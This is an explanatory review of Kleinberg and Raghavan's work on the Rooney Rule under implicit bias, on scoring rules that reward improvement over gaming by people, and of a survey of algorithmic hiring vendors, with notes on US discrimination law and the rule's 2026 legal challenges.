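# Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan on strategic behavior, implicit bias and hiring algorithms

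## The three papers and the ideas they start from

Between 2018 and 2020 the computer scientists Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan wrote three papers about how organizations select and score people. One is about hiring committees that undervalue applicants from a particular group, and a rule from American football that requires such committees to interview at least one of those applicants. Another is about what people do to raise their exam results, rankings and other scores. The third, which they wrote with Solon Barocas and Karen Levy, is a survey of companies that sell software for assessing job applicants and what those companies told the public about bias.

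Kleinberg is a professor of computer science at Cornell University. Raghavan did research with him one summer as an undergraduate, according to a profile by MIT's electrical engineering and computer science department, and returned to Cornell for a doctorate under his supervision. He finished it in 2021, so he was Kleinberg's student when all three papers came out. He is now an assistant professor at the MIT Sloan School of Management. Barocas was then at Microsoft Research and Cornell, and Levy was at Cornell.

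### Questions and methods

The earliest paper, *Selection Problems in the Presence of Implicit Bias* (2018), appeared in the proceedings of ITCS, a theoretical computer science conference. It describes a committee that must pick a few finalists from a large pool of applicants. Each applicant has a *potential*, a number that represents their true future performance, such as the citations an academic's lifetime of work will collect or the revenue an executive will bring in. The committee can't see this number, so it ranks applicants by its own estimates, which are too low for one group. Kleinberg and Raghavan wanted to know whether requiring the committee to include a finalist from that group would, on average, raise or lower the finalists' total potential. Lawyers and empirical researchers had argued about such rules for years, and Kleinberg and Raghavan were surprised that nobody had yet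 treated this part of the argument as a problem in probability. They built a deliberately simple model and proved a theorem about when the rule helps, but did not test it on real committees.

In the next paper, *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?* (2019), Kleinberg and Raghavan turn from the evaluator's estimates to the people being evaluated, who know roughly how the scoring works and act on that knowledge. They posted a first version in 2018 and presented the paper in 2019 at EC, the main computer science conference on economics. A classifier is a rule that sorts cases into categories, such as "hire" and "reject". Their running example is a teacher who grades students on an exam and on homework. The teacher wants students to learn the material but can see only the two marks. Each mark is a *feature*, something an evaluator can observe and score in place of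 what it cannot observe. Studying raises both marks. Cheating raises the exam mark, and copying answers from the internet raises the homework mark. The teacher controls only how much each mark counts toward the final grade, and Kleinberg and Raghavan ask whether any weighting would make studying the student's best plan.

Kleinberg and Raghavan apply the same structure to a restaurant that wants to rank higher on a review site. The site ranks restaurants by their ratings and number of visitors. An owner can buy fake reviews or pay people to check in, but can also improve the food, which raises both numbers.

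Kleinberg and Raghavan argue that some of the effort people put into raising their scores is what the evaluator wants. Most earlier work in computer science had treated all such effort as manipulation for the designer of the rule to block. Kleinberg and Raghavan quote the education researcher Daniel Koretz, who sorted test preparation into seven kinds, from working harder to cheating, and observed that advocates of high-stakes testing want only three of them. They also argue against keeping the rule secret, because information leaks out as people watch the decisions, and secrecy favors insiders who already know how the system works. A rule whose outcome nobody could influence would stop the gaming, but it would also give nobody a reason to improve. So they ask which kinds of effort a published rule can bring about, and they prove a theorem that answers the question.

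The survey of companies, *Mitigating Bias in Algorithmic Hiring* (2019), contains no theorems. In it, Raghavan, Barocas and two colleagues studied how firms that sell algorithmic assessments build them, check that they work, and examine them for bias. They released the paper as a preprint that year and presented it in 2020 at FAT*, a conference on fairness and accountability in computing now called FAccT. Outsiders had no access to the models or the employee data behind them, so the researchers read what the companies had published.

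Raghavan and colleagues began with 322 recruiting companies, most of them from a list of the best-funded start-ups. Thirty-nine had no website in English. Of the rest, 45 offered assessments for narrowing a pool of applicants. The researchers excluded 22 of these for not obviously using prediction or not offering an explicit assessment, and 5 for disclosing too little to judge, which left 18 vendors. In April 2019 they went through each vendor's website, following every internal link, downloading reports and watching webinars. They recorded what kind of assessment the vendor sold, what it was meant to predict, where the data came from, what evidence the vendor gave that it worked, and what the vendor promised about fairness. They did not ask for product demonstrations because they wanted only publicly available information. The survey is good evidence of what vendors chose to advertise but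 much weaker evidence of what their software did. Raghavan and colleagues acknowledge that a vendor may have done more than it described on its website, and that nobody could find the faults of a particular model from a website alone.

In all three papers, an evaluator cares about a quality it cannot observe, so it relies on an estimate or a feature that can mislead. A committee's estimate of potential misleads because the committee undervalues some candidates. An exam mark misleads when a student has raised it by cheating. With assessment software the difficulty starts earlier, because somebody has to decide what the program should predict, and Raghavan and colleagues doubt that anyone could define an objective measure of a "good" employee. Clients supply the data they have, such as performance reviews, sales figures and how long people stayed. If managers' reviews are biased against some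 group, a program that learns to predict them will learn the bias too.

The evaluator's options differ from paper to paper. The committee in the selection model still makes faulty estimates, but a rule limits how it may use them. The teacher in the effort model must use the exam and the homework but may weight them freely. A software vendor has more options than either, since it helps choose the features and often the target too.

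### The stages of hiring

Raghavan and colleagues divide hiring into four stages, though they warn that the boundaries blur. *Sourcing* builds the pool of candidates. *Screening* narrows the pool to the people the employer will interview. *Interviewing* follows, and *selection* is the decision about who gets an offer.

Despite its title, the selection paper is about screening. Its model ends when the committee draws up the list of finalists, before any interviews or offer. Kleinberg and Raghavan chose that endpoint because the rule they study governs who gets an interview, not who is hired. In their theorem, therefore, the rule "helps" when it produces a stronger shortlist, but an employer could still pass over the added finalist at the next stage.

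The vendors' products are also screening tools. They include questionnaires, games and "video interviews," in which a computer analyzes recordings of applicants answering set questions. Despite the name, employers use these recordings to decide whom to see in person.

The effort model applies at any stage of hiring where applicants know enough about the scoring to prepare for it. In Kleinberg and Raghavan's example, one candidate prepares for a job interview by learning material that will be useful in the job, while another memorizes answers to questions found online. Applicants can prepare for a screening questionnaire in the same two ways.

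### Implicit bias and the Rooney Rule

*Implicit bias* is a systematic undervaluing of one group's members by evaluators who do not intend to discriminate. It is systematic because the evaluators consistently err in the same direction for the same group, rather than guessing too high for some applicants and too low for others with no pattern. Kleinberg and Raghavan cite research on the evaluation of scientists, in which committees often rated women and minority candidates lower than others with the same level of achievement.

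In their mathematical model, a committee that undervalued people on purpose would produce the same shortlist as one that undervalued them by the same amount unintentionally. But intent matters to the choice of remedy. If discrimination came only from a few hostile people, an organization could look for them and remove them, but it has more reason to change the procedure if nearly everyone has the tendency and cannot reliably correct for it even when told about it.

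Kleinberg and Raghavan study the *Rooney Rule*, a requirement that at least one finalist interviewed for a job come from an underrepresented group. It began in the National Football League (NFL). At the end of the 2001 season, about 67% of the league's players and 6% of its head coaches were African American, according to Greenberg and Brenk's history of the rule. In September 2002, the lawyers Johnnie Cochran and Cyrus Mehri, working with the labor economist Janice Madden, published a report arguing that Black coaches had better records than white coaches but worse chances of getting a job. Cochran threatened to sue. The league set up a committee under Dan Rooney, the owner of the Pittsburgh Steelers, and on December 20, 2002, the committee recommended that every team hiring a head coach interview at least one minority candidate. Kleinberg and Raghavan date the rule to 2002, while the league's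 own account, *The Rooney Rule*, gives 2003, when teams began to follow it. The league fined the Detroit Lions $200,000 that year for not doing enough to comply.

The NFL has since widened the rule to require teams to interview at least two outside candidates who are women or people of color for a head coaching job. The mathematical model uses the original requirement of one.

Businesses took up the idea in the following decade. In 2015, President Obama urged large technology firms to use the rule when hiring executives. Amazon, Facebook, Microsoft and Pinterest adopted versions that covered women as well as minorities, and in 2017 Eric Holder, a former US attorney general, recommended the rule to Uber in a review of its workplace. More than 65 law firms adopted a related rule that year, the Mansfield Rule, and Bernstein compares the two. Under the Mansfield Rule's later form, women, LGBTQ+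 lawyers and members of minorities should make up at least 30% of the lawyers a firm considers for leadership roles, instead of a minimum of one.

Supporters of the Rooney Rule argue that bias keeps deserving people off the shortlist and that the rule puts some of them back. Opponents reply that a shortlist drawn entirely from the majority group may contain the strongest applicants despite the bias, especially when few people outside that group applied. The rule would then replace a stronger finalist with a weaker one, and might reinforce the stereotype it was meant to counter. Either side could be right about a given employer, depending on quantities such as the size of the bias and the make-up of the applicant pool, which the selection model relates to one another. Kleinberg and Raghavan add that an organization may have other reasons to want a diverse shortlist, which their calculation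 leaves out.

### US discrimination law in 2019

Bernstein also writes that the NFL created the rule partly to avoid a disparate impact lawsuit. Disparate impact law also matters to the companies in the vendor survey, because their customers can be sued over whom they hire.

The main statute is Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which bars employers from discriminating by race, color, religion, sex or national origin. Congress created the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) to enforce it. The EEOC's (1978) *Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures* explain how the government will judge a hiring test. The discussion below describes the law as it stood in 2019, when Raghavan and colleagues were working. In June 2026, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) issued an opinion that the Guidelines rest on an unconstitutional reading of Title VII.

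An employer can discriminate illegally in two ways. *Disparate treatment* means treating candidates differently because of a protected characteristic, for instance by requiring a higher test score from women than from men. *Disparate impact* means that a procedure applied equally to everyone affects protected groups unequally, which is unlawful if the inequality is unjustified or avoidable. The Supreme Court established liability for disparate impact in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* in 1971, and Congress wrote it into statute in 1991.

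Federal agencies use the *four-fifths rule* to decide whether effects are unequal enough to matter. Under this rule of thumb, they flag a procedure if one group's selection rate is below 80% of the highest group's rate. Suppose that 100 men and 100 women take a test, and 50 of the men and 35 of the women pass. The women's selection rate of 35% is 70% of the men's rate of 50%, so the test would be flagged. It would have met the standard if 40 women had passed.

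The rule depends on the ratio between the pass rates, not the difference between them. Pass rates of 95% and 80% are also 15 percentage points apart, but their ratio is about 0.84, so the test satisfies the rule. When the numbers are small, one person can change the result. If ten men and ten women take a test and five men pass, the test fails the rule if three women pass and satisfies it if four do. Under the Guidelines, a shortfall may therefore not count against the test if the numbers are small and the difference is not statistically significant. A difference that satisfies the rule may still count against the test if it is significant in both statistical and practical terms.

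Failing the four-fifths rule helps a plaintiff show that a test has a disparate impact, but this is only the first step in a lawsuit and does not by itself make the test illegal. The employer may then defend the test as a business necessity, usually with evidence that it identifies people who can do the job. If that defense succeeds, the plaintiff can still win by showing that another procedure would have served the employer about as well with less disparity. Raghavan and colleagues present this as the most common reading of Title VII and note that some legal scholars think the statute protects minorities more strongly.

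The employer's defense turns on *validity*, meaning evidence that an assessment's scores say something true about performance on the job. The Guidelines accept three kinds:

- *Criterion validity* is a statistical link between scores and some measure of job performance. A test for salespeople has it if those who score higher go on to sell more.
- *Content validity* comes from a test that reproduces important parts of the work itself, as when a software company asks a programmer to write code.
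- *Construct validity* requires two things: that the test measures a general characteristic, such as leadership, and that the characteristic is important for doing the job well.

The hidden-quality problem affects each kind differently. A criterion study needs a measure of performance, and if that measure is a supervisor's rating, the study shows only that the test predicts what supervisors think. A construct such as grit can't be observed directly, so researchers have to check a new test of it against older tests, which don't always agree with one another. Content validity avoids much of this problem when an employer can give applicants a fair sample of the job, which is easier for typing or coding than for a career whose results will take twenty years to appear.

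Under the Guidelines, an employer must produce such evidence only if its procedure has a disparate impact. A validity study must then include a search for less harmful alternatives, and if two procedures are about equally valid, the employer should use the one with the smaller disparity.

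## When requiring a finalist from an undervalued group improves the shortlist

### The model

In Kleinberg and Raghavan's selection model, a committee fills k places on a shortlist from two groups of applicants. There are n applicants from the majority group and αn from the minority group. The *group ratio* α, assumed to be at most 1, is the number of minority applicants per majority applicant. If α is 0.3 and 100 people apply from the majority group, 30 apply from the minority group.

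Every applicant's potential is a random draw from the same distribution, a *power law*. The chance that a potential is at least t is t to the power −(1+δ), where the *tail parameter* δ is a positive number that determines how rare exceptional applicants are. At δ = 1, one applicant in 100 has a potential of 10 or more, and one in 10,000 has 100 or more. A smaller δ makes such applicants more common and widens the gap between the best and the next best. Kleinberg and Raghavan chose this distribution because it roughly fits output in many creative professions, such as academics' citations and musicians' sales.

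The committee sees the true potential of majority applicants but divides the potential of every minority applicant by the *bias factor* β, a number above 1. It shortlists the k applicants with the highest estimated potential, and its payoff is the sum of their true potentials.

If the committee has already picked a minority candidate, the Rooney Rule changes nothing. Otherwise, the committee must drop its weakest finalist and add the best minority candidate. An organization adopts the rule before it knows who will apply, so Kleinberg and Raghavan compare average payoffs over many possible applicant pools.

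### Infinite bias

The calculation is simplest when β is so large that the committee ranks every majority applicant above every minority applicant. Let there be two finalists, and let z* be the average potential of the best majority applicant. In a large pool, the second-best majority applicant averages δ/(1+δ) times z*, and the best of the αn minority applicants averages α^(1/(1+δ)) times z*.

Without the rule, the committee takes the two best majority applicants. With it, the committee takes the best from each group. The top majority applicant is on both shortlists, so only the other place matters, and the rule pays if and only if α^(1/(1+δ)) is greater than δ/(1+δ). Put in terms of the group ratio, the condition is

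α > (δ/(1+δ))^(1+δ)

At δ = 1 the right-hand side is 1/4. With 100 majority and 36 minority applicants, the best minority applicant averages 0.6 z* and the second-best majority applicant 0.5 z*, so the rule improves the shortlist. If there are only 16 minority applicants, the best of them averages 0.4 z*, and the rule no longer improves the shortlist.

Power laws put so much distance between first and second place that the best of 36 people can be better, on average, than the second best of 100. Kleinberg and Raghavan consider an alternative shortlist, made by splitting the 100 majority applicants into two halves and picking the best of each. Both picks should be at least as good as the best of 36, and one of them is the best majority applicant of all. At δ = 1, the best of each half averages 0.71 z*, so the pair averages 1.41 z* in total. But the better of the two averages z*, which leaves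 only 0.41 z* for the other. The Rooney Rule keeps the better one and replaces the other with the best of the 36, who averages 0.6 z*.

### Finite bias

When β is finite, the committee sometimes shortlists a minority candidate without being required to. It does so when the candidate is outstanding, so the rule changes the shortlist mostly in searches where the best minority candidate is less impressive. A fair test of the rule has to count only the searches where it changes the shortlist.

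Kleinberg and Raghavan found the exact condition for large pools. Write p for δ/(1+δ) and c for α/β^(1+δ). With two finalists, the rule pays if and only if

α^(1−p) × [1 − (c/(1+c))^p × (1 + p/(1+c))] > p/(1+c)^(1+p)

The left side is the added candidate's contribution and the right side is the displaced candidate's, both as fractions of z*. Searches in which the rule does not change the shortlist count as zero. The quantity c is the group ratio as it appears to the biased committee. With α = 0.3, β = 10 and δ = 1, c is 0.003, so the top candidates among 300 minority applicants look to the committee like the top candidates from a group of 3.

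Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that if the rule would improve the shortlist under infinite bias, it also does so whenever the bias β is above some threshold β*. With equal groups and δ = 1, the condition becomes β(β−1)² > 4/3, so β* is about 1.85. The rule then helps only if the committee sees a minority candidate with a potential of 100 as a 54 or worse.

The threshold rises quickly as the minority group shrinks. At δ = 1, the formula gives a β* of about 2.9 when α is 0.5 and about 8.9 when α is 0.3. At α = 0.25, no amount of bias is enough for the rule to help. So when the group is heavily outnumbered, the rule improves a two-person shortlist in this model only if the committee's bias is extreme.

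The tail parameter has a less predictable effect. The table shows results for two finalists at three values of δ. Its last column gives the added finalist's average potential as a multiple of the displaced finalist's, so the rule improves the shortlist when the number is above 1.

| δ | α needed under infinite bias | Added ÷ displaced finalist at α = 0.3, β = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.19 | 0.98 |
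| 1 | 0.25 | 1.01 |
| 3 | 0.32 | 0.99 |

At δ = 3, a group ratio of 0.3 is too low for the rule to improve the shortlist, even under infinite bias. At δ = 0.5, that ratio would be high enough under infinite bias but is too low under tenfold bias, because the most exceptional minority candidates then reach the shortlist without the rule. This happens in only about 2% of searches, but those searches supply about 28% of the best minority candidate's average potential, and the rule adds nothing in them. The margins in the table are also very small, so an organization would need to know its own α, β and δ far more precisely than any employer does to tell whether the rule would improve its shortlist.

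A rule that improves shortlists on average may still weaken the shortlist in most searches. Kleinberg and Raghavan also calculated how often the swap brings in a stronger person, which is about 40% of the time in the middle row of the table. The other 60% of swaps weaken the shortlist, but the gains are larger than the losses.

### Longer shortlists and bounded potential

Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that if the rule improves a shortlist of k finalists, it also improves one of k+1, as long as the shortlist stays very short compared with the pool. On a longer list, the rule displaces a weaker finalist. At δ = 1 the third-best majority applicant averages three-eighths of z*, so under infinite bias the required group ratio falls from 1/4 with two finalists to 9/64, or about 0.14, with three. β* falls even more sharply. At α = 0.3 and δ = 1, their formula puts it at about 8.9 for two finalists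 and 2.5 for three. The case for the rule is therefore much stronger for an employer that interviews several people than for one that interviews only two.

In some jobs, there is a limit to how much one employee can achieve, so performance does not follow a power law. For these jobs, Kleinberg and Raghavan assume two groups of equal size, two finalists and any continuous distribution of applicant quality with a maximum. The bias can take almost any form, as long as the committee's estimates of minority candidates never exceed some level below that maximum. With enough applicants, the rule always raises the expected quality of the shortlist. The best applicants in both groups are then close to the maximum, so without the rule the bias would keep minority candidates off the shortlist. The rule replaces the second-best majority applicant with the best minority applicant.

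The theorem gives no figure for how many applicants are enough, and the gain can be slight. For example, if potentials are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and each group has 100 applicants, the best applicant in a group has an average potential of 0.990 and the second best 0.980.

### Estimating bias from past hires

An organization that wants to use these results needs a value for β. Kleinberg and Raghavan show how to estimate it from a record of hires. Suppose a firm makes one hire a year for m years, the group ratio stays at α, and N of the hires come from the minority group. The value of β that makes this record most likely is

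((m/N − 1) × α)^(1/(1+δ))

With 30 hires and an α of 0.5, an unbiased committee would hire 10 minority candidates on average. If the actual number is 10, the estimate is 1, meaning no bias. If it is 5, the estimate at δ = 1 is about 1.6.

The formula assumes that bias caused the whole shortfall. It would still give 1.6 if the firm made five hires instead of ten because minority candidates turned down more offers, because fewer of them were qualified, or by chance. The result also depends on δ, and the same hiring record gives about 1.8 at δ = 0.5 and 1.3 at δ = 3.

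The quality of the people hired is not a reliable measure of how biased a department is. Kleinberg and Raghavan imagine two university departments that each interview one candidate from each group, with potentials of 1, 5, 9 or 13, all equally likely. One department hires the minority candidate only if they are more than twice as good as the other candidate, and the second only if they are more than three times as good. Minority hires average 10 at the less biased department and 9 at the more biased one, even though the more biased department sets them a higher bar.

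### Testing the assumptions

The argument depends most on the assumption that both groups' potentials come from the same distribution. If minority applicants' potentials were actually lower by a factor of β and the committee judged everybody correctly, it would draw up the same shortlists as the biased committee in the model, but every swap would replace a stronger finalist with a weaker one. Shortlists alone therefore can't show whether a committee is biased. That requires other evidence, such as experiments that change only the name on an application.

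Kleinberg and Raghavan reply that in many settings the differences between groups seem small compared with the effects of bias, and that equal groups are the natural case to understand first. The conclusion can also hold when the groups differ somewhat. In the earlier example with 36 minority applicants, the rule would still improve the shortlist until every minority applicant's potential was a sixth lower.

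The theorem applies only if the committee undervalues minority candidates, consciously or not, and still picks the best of them as the required finalist. A committee that resented the rule could meet it by inviting a weak one.

Real estimates also contain random error, which the model leaves out. In *On Fair Selection in the Presence of Implicit Variance*, Emelianov, Gast and colleagues (2020) studied an unbiased committee whose estimates are noisier for one group than for the other. A very high score from the noisier group is more likely to be partly luck, so a committee that picks the top scorers picks too many people from that group. Emelianov and colleagues proved that requiring equal selection rates always raises the average quality of those selected.

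This supports the idea that a quota can improve quality, but a quota doesn't always help the same people. If a committee has little experience of judging women, its estimates of women may be noisier. When it selects fewer than half of the applicants, requiring equal selection rates would then give women fewer places than they would get without a quota. A quota also isn't guaranteed to improve quality if the committee knows how noisy its estimates are and allows for it.

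The model also holds the bias factor constant. In *The Effect of the Rooney Rule on Implicit Bias in the Long Term* (2021), Celis, Hays and colleagues let a panel's bias shrink as it gains experience with the minority candidates it selects. When applicants greatly outnumber places, their model predicts that bias falls much faster under the rule than without it. In an experiment with online workers, those who had to follow the rule chose more minority candidates than it required. This counts against the worry that the rule reinforces stereotypes, though online workers choosing candidates for a small fee have little at stake.

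Another simplification in the model is that it has only one disadvantaged group. A committee biased against both women and Black candidates can meet a requirement to interview one of each by choosing a white woman and a Black man, and still overlook a Black woman who is better than either. In *Selection in the Presence of Implicit Bias* (2022), Mehrotra, Pradelski and Vishnoi showed that separate minimums for each group recover only part of the quality lost to bias, and that adding minimums for people in both groups recovers almost all of it.

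### From the shortlist to the job

The model adds up the potential of all the finalists, but most searches end with one hire. If interviews revealed everyone's true potential, the rule could never lead to a worse hire in this model. It changes the shortlist only when every finalist would otherwise be from the majority group, and it replaces the weakest of them, who would not have been hired anyway. With infinite bias, α = 0.3 and δ = 1, the person hired would have about 14% more potential on average. But if the interviewers were as biased as the screeners, they would reject the added finalist and the rule would not change who was hired.

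Real interviews fall somewhere in between. In *"Soft" Affirmative Action and Minority Recruitment* (2021), Fershtman and Pavan found that policies that raise the share of minority candidates under consideration can reduce minority hiring when evaluations of those candidates are noisier, even if the candidates are just as good and nobody is biased. In the two-stage version of Emelianov and colleagues' model, the employer learns candidates' true quality after shortlisting them. Equal selection rates can do slight harm in that model too, when the shortlist is of middling length.

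The effect also depends on whether the interviewers look for the same things as the screeners. In *Algorithmic Hiring and Diversity* (2025), Parasurama and Ipeirotis examined nearly 800,000 applications to technology firms and found that shortlists with equal numbers of men and women did little to diversify hiring when the screening algorithm's criteria closely matched the hiring manager's. The women added to such a list scored lower on the criteria the manager will apply. Parasurama and Ipeirotis propose adding candidates whom the manager would probably have overlooked but would still rate as competitive.

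### The rule in football

None of the ten head-coaching vacancies in the 2026 hiring cycle went to an African American, according to Jax Today's *Florida attorney general warns NFL to scrap ‘Rooney Rule’* (2026), and the league had three Black head coaches for its 32 teams, or about 9%, compared with 6% before the rule. These figures are discouraging, but they can't show what would have happened without the rule, and with so few vacancies a year, the number of Black head coaches varies a lot by chance. The figures also don't measure the quality of the shortlists, which the theorem is about.

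In *‘I don’t want to be the Rooney’*, an ESPN report for which more than 20 coaches spoke about the problems they face, Rhim, Kahler and Reid (2026) write that coaches consider the Rooney Rule rigged against them. If a team has already chosen its coach, an interview held to satisfy the rule cannot change the outcome, however strong the added candidate is.

The league now requires at least two outside candidates, including for general manager and coordinator jobs, ESG Dive reports. This goes beyond the rule that the theorem covers, and Kleinberg and Raghavan left open how many reserved places would be best. Since 2020 the league has also given extra draft picks to teams that lose a minority coach or executive to a top job elsewhere, according to the NFL. In the model's terms, this is an attempt to raise α by giving teams a reason to develop more candidates.

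### Legal challenges

The NFL faces legal challenges from opposite directions. Brian Flores, a former head coach of the Miami Dolphins, sued the league and three teams for racial discrimination in February 2022 and soon added three more teams to the suit. According to Kaplan's *NFL, Brian Flores Fight Over Sealed League Diversity Documents* (2026), the two sides spent four years arguing over whether the case belonged in court or in arbitration. The courts kept it, though three teams are still appealing. The exchange of evidence is due to end on January 8, 2027.

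Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, argues instead that the NFL's Rooney Rule discriminates by requiring interviews based on race. He told the league to suspend the rule in March 2026 and issued a subpoena in May. The NFL replied that the rule sets no hiring quota and doesn't permit teams to consider race or sex when they hire. In a letter of May 13, Uthmeier answered by quoting the league's earlier statement that the rule "aims to increase the number of minorities hired" (Florida Attorney General, 2026). Putterman (2026) writes that the outcome will probably depend on whether Uthmeier can find somebody the rule has harmed.

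The NFL defends the rule by saying that teams may interview as many people as they like, so nobody loses an interview because of it. In the model, however, the number of finalists is fixed, so the rule always displaces someone. If the NFL is right about how its teams behave, the rule can only add to the shortlist's total potential, and its only drawback is the time the extra interviews take.

Federal enforcers are pursuing employers over the same practice. Andrea Lucas, who chairs the EEOC, says employers may not consider race or sex even when deciding whom to interview, according to NPR's *Can the NFL's Rooney Rule survive the DEI backlash?* (2026). Many employers had thought diverse shortlists were lawful as long as the final decision ignored race and sex. The EEOC is suing the New York Times, alleging that it kept a qualified white man out of a final round of interviews because of his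 race or sex. The Times denies this and says it hired the best candidate.

The EEOC has also investigated Nike, partly over its diverse shortlists, which the company says it no longer uses. In August 2026 the agency dropped a court action to enforce its subpoena after Nike supplied documents, according to Olson's *Civil rights agency moves to drop subpoena action against Nike* (2026). The NFL's rule was still in operation on December 1, 2026, according to VAVEL's *How NFL Teams Earn Extra Third Round Draft Picks Under Rooney Rule* (2026).

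## When a scoring rule rewards improvement rather than gaming

The selection model takes applicants' potential as fixed. In Kleinberg and Raghavan's 2019 paper on effort, people can change the features an evaluator sees, either by gaming or by improvement. *Gaming* is effort, such as copying homework answers, that raises a feature without adding anything the evaluator cares about. *Improvement* is effort the evaluator values, such as studying.

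Effort can be unwanted without being dishonest. Kleinberg and Raghavan cite Virginia Eubanks, who wrote about software that predicts which children are at risk. If the software counts a family's use of food stamps or public housing as a warning sign, parents may turn down help they need for fear of a high risk score.

### Earlier models

Once people make a measure their goal, it tends to stop being a good measure. Economists call this Goodhart's law. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) illustrates it with the number of books in a family's home, which is closely correlated with a child's success at school. If a school used that number to choose students, parents could fill an attic with unread books.

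Hardt and colleagues describe a game with two moves. The evaluator publishes a classifier, as regulations sometimes require, and then each person may alter their features, with some effort or expense, to get a better result. The evaluator wants to classify people correctly by their original features. Suppose that children from homes with at least 100 books do well, and that any family would buy up to 40 more to get a place. If a school requires 140 books, it admits the same families it would have admitted by requiring 100 if nobody could buy any. Its decisions are just as accurate, but many families have paid for useless books. The model also leaves out children who get in by learning more, because the correct decision depends only on the original features.

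The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom studied a related problem in 1991. In their multitask model, a worker divides effort among several tasks, and the employer can measure some of them better than others. Large bonuses for the easily measured tasks draw effort away from the rest, so small bonuses may work better. The measurements are also noisy and workers dislike risk, which further limits how closely the employer should tie pay to results. In Kleinberg and Raghavan's model, marks contain no noise and the teacher can award points freely, but different mixes of effort can produce exactly the same marks.

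### The model

In the effort model, a person has a fixed budget of effort to divide among several actions. The way they divide it is their *effort profile*. One unit of effort on an action contributes a fixed amount, the *conversion rate* a, to each feature that the action affects. The value of feature i is

f_i(a_1i x_1 + a_2i x_2 + …)

where x_1 is the effort spent on the first action, a_1i is that action's conversion rate for feature i, and so on. The function f_i always rises, but it may flatten out, so the tenth hour of work can add less to a mark than the first.

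The evaluator knows the conversion rates but sees only the features. It announces a score that must be *monotone*, meaning that the score never falls when features rise and that there is always some feature whose increase would raise it. A person who wants the highest score will therefore use the whole budget. The simplest monotone score is linear. It multiplies each feature by a *feature weight* w and adds the results.

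### The classroom example

Suppose a student can study, cheat on the test or copy the homework, and an hour of each affects the two marks as follows.

| Action | Added to test mark | Added to homework mark |
|---|---|---|
| Studying | 2 | 2 |
| Cheating on the test | 3 | 0 |
| Copying homework | 0 | 3 |

Assume for now that each hour spent on an activity adds as much as the last. If the test has weight w and the homework has weight 1 − w, an hour of studying adds 2w + 2(1 − w) = 2 points to the final grade. An hour of cheating on the test adds 3w, and an hour of copying homework adds 3(1 − w). Neither adds more than 2 points when w is between 1/3 and 2/3. Cheating is the fastest way to raise either mark alone, but studying raises both, so a teacher can make studying the best plan by balancing the weights. If the test counted for 80% of the grade, an hour of cheating on it would add 2.4 points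 and the student would cheat.

Now suppose that cheating on the test and copying each add 5 instead of 3. The student can match an hour of studying with 0.4 hours of cheating and 0.4 hours of copying. That leaves 0.2 hours to raise the marks further, so the student won't study under any monotone score.

Diminishing returns affect which weights work, but not whether any do. If the original rates apply, except that further work raises the test mark only half as fast for a student who spends all their time studying, the test's weight must be between 1/2 and 4/5.

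### Substitutability

The number that separates the two cases is the *substitutability* κ of the wanted action. It is the least effort, on any mix of actions, that matches every feature gain from one unit of the wanted action. If y_k is the effort on action k in the replacement mix, and the wanted action is j, then κ is the smallest possible value of

y_1 + y_2 + …

such that a_1i y_1 + a_2i y_2 + … is at least a_ji for every feature i, with no y below zero. This is a linear program, a type of problem that computers solve quickly. The answer is never above 1, because one unit of the wanted action always matches itself. For studying, κ is 1 when cheating adds 3 and 0.8 when it adds 5.

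Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that κ determines whether any monotone score can lead the person to put effort into the wanted action. If κ is below 1, none can, because the person could shift that effort to the replacement mix, keep every feature at least as high and have effort left over.

If κ is 1, some linear score makes it optimal to spend the whole budget on the wanted action. The proof uses duality. Every linear program that has a solution has a dual, a second linear program with the same optimal value. Here, solving the dual gives the feature weights that earn the most points for a unit of the wanted action, provided that no action earns more than 1 point per unit. When κ is 1, these weights give the wanted action exactly 1 point per unit, so no other action beats it, and the evaluator can use them as the score.

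The classroom example illustrates both outcomes. When cheating adds 3, weights of 1/4 on each mark make an hour of studying worth 1 point and an hour of cheating worth 0.75. When cheating adds 5, each weight must be at most 1/5 to keep an hour of cheating from earning more than 1 point. An hour of studying is then worth at most 2/5 + 2/5 = 0.8, which is κ.

In this model, if any monotone score can make the desired action optimal, a linear score can too, so a complicated score has no advantage over a linear one.

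However, the theorem counts a tie as a success. If cheating adds 4, κ is still 1, but only equal weights work, and with those weights an hour of studying, cheating or copying adds the same 2 points. A student would have no reason to prefer studying, so a real teacher would want studying to add more points than cheating or copying.

### Encouraging several actions at once

An evaluator may want people to do several things. For example, a student might take a mathematics test and a reading test. An hour of mathematics practice adds 3 to the mathematics mark, an hour of reading practice adds 3 to the reading mark, and an hour of test-taking tricks adds 2 to both. A teacher can get the student to practice either subject by counting only that subject's test. But no score can get the student to practice both, because half an hour of each kind of practice adds 1.5 to each mark, and tricks add the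 same in only 45 minutes.

Kleinberg and Raghavan extend κ to sets of actions by finding the mix of wanted actions that is easiest to replace. If κ for the set is 1, the evaluator can produce any division of effort among those actions by choosing suitable weights. If it is below 1, the person always leaves out at least one of them.

Choosing the best achievable profile can therefore be very hard. Suppose there are dozens of skills and many shortcuts, and each shortcut makes one pair of skills incompatible. A teacher who wants students to practice as many skills as possible must then find the largest group with no incompatible pair. This problem is NP-hard, meaning that no known algorithm solves every large case in a reasonable time. The task is easier if all the wanted actions are compatible, or if there are few enough to check every combination.

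### One score for different people

The theorem covers one person, or a group whose members all have the same conversion rates. Alon, Dobson and colleagues (2020), in *Multiagent Evaluation Mechanisms*, studied what happens when those rates differ between people. Their example has two students, here called Ana and Ben. If Ana spends all her time studying, she gains 4 on the test and p on the homework. If she spends it all cheating, she gains 9 on the homework. Ben gains p on the test and 4 on the homework if he spends all his time studying, and 9 on the test if he spends it all cheating.

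A teacher who could grade them separately would count only the test for Ana and only the homework for Ben. Under a common score, the outcome depends on p:

- At p = 6, equal weights work. Studying adds 10 marks in total and cheating adds 9.
- At p = 4, no linear score works. Ana will study only if the test counts at least 1.25 times as much as the homework, and Ben only if the homework counts at least 1.25 times as much as the test. But a grade equal to the lower of the two marks does work, because cheating raises only one of them.
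- At p = 1, no monotone score works. Ana's honest marks are 4 and 1, and Ben's are 1 and 4. By cheating half the time, Ana can get 2 and 5, which beats Ben on both. To keep her honest, the teacher would have to score her honest marks above Ben's. The same argument requires Ben's to score above Ana's.

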